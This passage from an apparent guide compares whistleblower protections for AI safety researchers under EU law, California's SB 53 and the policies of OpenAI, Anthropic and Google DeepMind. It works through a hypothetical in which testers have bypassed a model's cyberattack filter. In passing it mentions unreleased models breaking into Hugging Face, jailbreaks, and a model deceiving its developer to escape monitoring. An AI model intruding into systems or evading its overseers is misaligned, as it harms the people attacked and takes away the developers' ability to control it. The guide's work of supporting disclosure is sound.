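The European Union protects more kinds of people than California does, but only if they report a breach of law. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch, in their online guide to the two laws, list employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers among those the directive protects. The employer must prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report.

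A dangerous capability is not in itself a breach of the AI Act, but a researcher can report a company that fails to meet the Act's duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch give the example of a model with inadequate protection against hackers. They consider it unclear whether the Directive covers a risk that comes only from a company's internal use of a model. That is a large gap, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased.

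The researcher can report to her organisation, to a public authority or to both at once. Organisations with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has an online reporting tool. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can send documents anonymously in any EU language, then answer questions through a secure inbox.

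eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is too slow for a model due out in a fortnight. The office gained formal powers to investigate and enforce in August, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that it prefers to begin with technical discussions with the company. Koivula and Koch expect that a report to a national authority will bring the strongest protection, although countries may be late in adding the AI Act to their whistleblower laws.

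### What the companies promise

Company policies can cover people and concerns that the law leaves out, but an employee may not be able to enforce them in court. The three companies differ greatly in how much they have published:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published policy | A general policy, revised in January 2026 | A policy on breaches of its safety framework, from December 2025 | None, as of January 2026 |
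| Does it cover a new dangerous capability? | Yes | Only if the company breaks its framework in handling it | Not public |
| Who receives a report | Managers, or the Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Not public |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Not public |
| Main omissions | Deadlines for safety concerns, and a way to appeal | The policies on other kinds of misconduct | The whole policy |

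OpenAI (2026) includes "emerging risk from new model capabilities" among the safety concerns staff should raise, along with breaches of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. It prefers that staff start with ordinary discussion. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team, openly or through an anonymous line. Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI forbids retaliation and tells staff they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without warning the company.

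In the misconduct section of its policy, OpenAI says it aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person who raised it when the review has ended. The engineer's report would therefore have no response deadline unless the finding was urgent enough for the escalation protocol that OpenAI announced in August. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier company. It also notes that OpenAI does not mention the monthly updates SB 53 requires. The law entitles covered employees to those updates anyway.

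Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic has also committed to monitoring how well the system works and having outsiders review it, which AIWI considers a first among frontier developers. But a capability can be dangerous without anyone breaking the company's rules. Anthropic says the rules did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, so a tester alarmed by that model would have had no breach to report. The tester would have needed one of the other channels in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns.

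Google DeepMind presumably has internal rules for its staff, but AIWI found in January 2026 that the company had not published them. Outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, therefore cannot compare its promises with those of its competitors.

The published policies also do not explain who approves a research paper. OpenAI's policy does not cover this, and Anthropic's deals only with breaches of its framework. A researcher who expects to publish should ask for the approval rules in writing when she joins, because she will find it harder to tell a safety objection from a commercial one after she has an alarming result. She should ask who can refuse, on what grounds and how quickly.

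### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have had outside safety experts working beside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The six can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company may insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from the group's reports and ask for delays.

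The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority, because examiners work for a regulator that can give orders, while METR can only publish or complain. Still, an evaluator who already knows the systems can understand a technical warning far sooner than an official at the attorney general's office.

People who share an office with evaluators will presumably talk to them, but that does not make their conversations protected reports. METR is neither a public authority nor the engineer's superior, so SB 53 does not list it as a recipient. OpenAI's policy from January allows reports to government bodies but treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him in October for how he had communicated with METR. Before raising a concern with an evaluator, an employee should ask Compliance in writing whether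 the agreement allows it and whether the rule against retaliation applies.

Outside evaluators have little legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not shield their organisations from retaliation, so a company could respond to an unwelcome report by ending their access. However, according to AIWI, Anthropic's policy seems to let research partners use its anonymous channel.

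### Researchers with no tie to the company

An independent researcher usually has to rely on a company's disclosure policy, which describes the flaws the company wants reported, or on its bug bounty, which pays for reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for such reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

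Even the companies that do mention AI often exclude what a safety researcher is most likely to find. In the study, 90% of these companies accept reports of model extraction (copying a model by questioning it), 45% accept reports of harmful output, and 27% accept reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A report that a chatbot explains how to make a weapon would usually fall into one of the last two groups, so a company that pays for extraction reports may reject it. Companies may have practical reasons for these exclusions, since jailbreaks are common and hard to fix one at a time.

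Some disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A researcher who tests outside the accepted scope may lose this protection as well as any reward. Piao and colleagues cite other researchers who criticise AI companies for lacking such promises, and who want legal protection, a standard report form and a way to share reports with other affected companies. A safe harbour would remove one reason to stay silent, but it would not stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action. A researcher who wants to test whether a model will help with biological weapons should get the developer's written permission first.

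*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a clearing house because a report to one company does not reach the others. Congress would choose a coordinator inside the US government to receive evidence of dangerous capabilities from companies and independent researchers. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, including government agencies able to respond. The paper also asks developers to set up procedures for receiving such reports from outsiders.

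A confidential coordinator would suit the engineer's discovery better than a system built for software flaws, because it does not depend on one company being able to fix the problem. It would also be less likely than a public warning to alert competitors. The main risk is that an office holding every such report would be a very attractive target for spies, so it would need to store the details more securely than in an ordinary inbox.

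California has something similar on a small scale. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the state's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Most such incidents involve harm that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A researcher's discovery of a capability that nobody has misused yet will therefore usually not fit the definition.

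### One finding and three people

Suppose the engineer's company plans to release her model in two weeks. The company has added a filter to stop people from using the model to attack computer systems, but testers have got around it. Three people know this: the engineer, who works in California; a contractor there who tests models under a confidentiality agreement; and a researcher at a Belgian university that has agreed to test the model before release. None of them can persuade the project's manager to wait.

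| | The engineer | The contractor | The university researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling someone senior at the company | SB 53 protects her | Only company policy or the contract | The Directive, if she reports a breach of EU law |
| Telling a public authority | SB 53 protects her | SB 53 does not | The Directive, on the same condition |
| Publishing the details | No protection under SB 53 | No protection, and probably a breach of contract | Protection only in limited circumstances |

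The engineer's job is to assess risk, so she should count as a covered employee. She still needs a reason to expect more than $1 billion of damage. As a hypothetical example, if three million machines run the vulnerable system and each costs $400 to repair, one attack would cost $1.2 billion. A lawyer might question whether repairs count as damage to property, so the engineer should also check whether the company's framework allows a release with a filter that testers have beaten. If it doesn't, she can also report a breach of the framework, provided her employer is a large frontier developer.

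The contractor may know as much as an employee and have almost none of this protection. SB 53 and California's general law cover employees, though the Institute for Law & AI thinks that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that he is one. SB 53 also stops companies from using contracts to silence covered employees, but it does not clearly cover the contractor, so his confidentiality agreement may stand. OpenAI promises in its policy not to retaliate against anyone who provides services to it. This helps, but a company that does not renew his contract may never have to explain why. The federal bill would help him more than either California law. Until it passes, he should check whether his agreement has an exception for reports to the government, and ask a lawyer whether another law provides one.

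The university researcher has to connect the finding to the AI Act. Reporting that the company has not reduced a serious risk its own tests revealed would describe a possible breach, while reporting only that the model is dangerous may not be enough. Her position is less certain while the model remains unreleased. The law governing her agreement may also matter. Koivula and Koch think that someone based in the EU has protection even under a foreign contract, while AIWI links protection to contracts under EU law. If she had found the capability by using the public version at home, she might lack the professional connection that the Directive and the AI Office's reporting tool require. But she would also have no confidentiality agreement to break, and could file an ordinary complaint with the AI Office.

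With two weeks left, all three should tell someone above the project manager the same day. The engineer and the researcher can write to an authority at the same time, since neither SB 53 nor the Directive requires them to wait for the company to answer.

### Telling an authority and publishing the details

Legal protection for reporting a danger to an authority does not extend to publishing it. SB 53 does not explicitly protect going public, even when people are in imminent danger. The federal bill does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports. OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and Daniel Kokotajlo remained bound by confidentiality even though he refused its exit agreement.

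The Directive gives the broadest protection for going public. It can protect a researcher who does so after the company or an authority has failed to act within the time limit, or who reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public. It can also protect her if she has good reason to fear that an authority would expose her to retaliation or is working with the company. Countries have applied these conditions differently. Even when she meets one, she may disclose trade secrets only as far as necessary to expose the breach. She could probably justify announcing that a company was about to release a model with a filter that did not work, but not publishing the prompts that get past it.

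The same distinction affects how she collects evidence. Koivula and Koch suggest that photographing a work screen with a personal phone, with its Wi-Fi off, is generally safer than taking a screenshot. That may suit someone documenting fraud, but it is poor advice when the evidence explains how to attack a computer system, because it puts a dangerous method on an ordinary phone. OpenAI also treats removing documents from its systems as theft unless the law protects the removal. It is better to write a dated account in general terms and record where the logs are, so that an investigator can demand them from the company.

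AIWI's advice to see a lawyer first matters because the order in which someone acts can determine which laws protect her. For example, someone who believes her company has misled investors loses one federal protection against retaliation if she tells only her employer and not the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. AIWI cites an SEC figure that 95% of the retaliation cases it documented involved people who had first reported internally.

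That figure probably overstates the risk of using internal channels. AIWI itself reports that 75% of whistleblowers in successful SEC cases in 2021 had also first raised their concerns inside their companies. If most whistleblowers report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve people who did so, even if the choice of channel doesn't affect the risk. Employers also can't retaliate over confidential reports they never hear about. The figure is still a good reason to get advice early, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

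The lawyer should work for the employee, since a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest. The employee can explain the problem without sending the logs, and should ask before sharing anything confidential. If she is unsure whether her concern is worth reporting, AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. Much of this guidance, including the EU guide and the article on Congress, comes from AIWI or its founder, Karl Koch, who campaigns for stronger protections. This is another reason to have a lawyer check it against current law and her contract.
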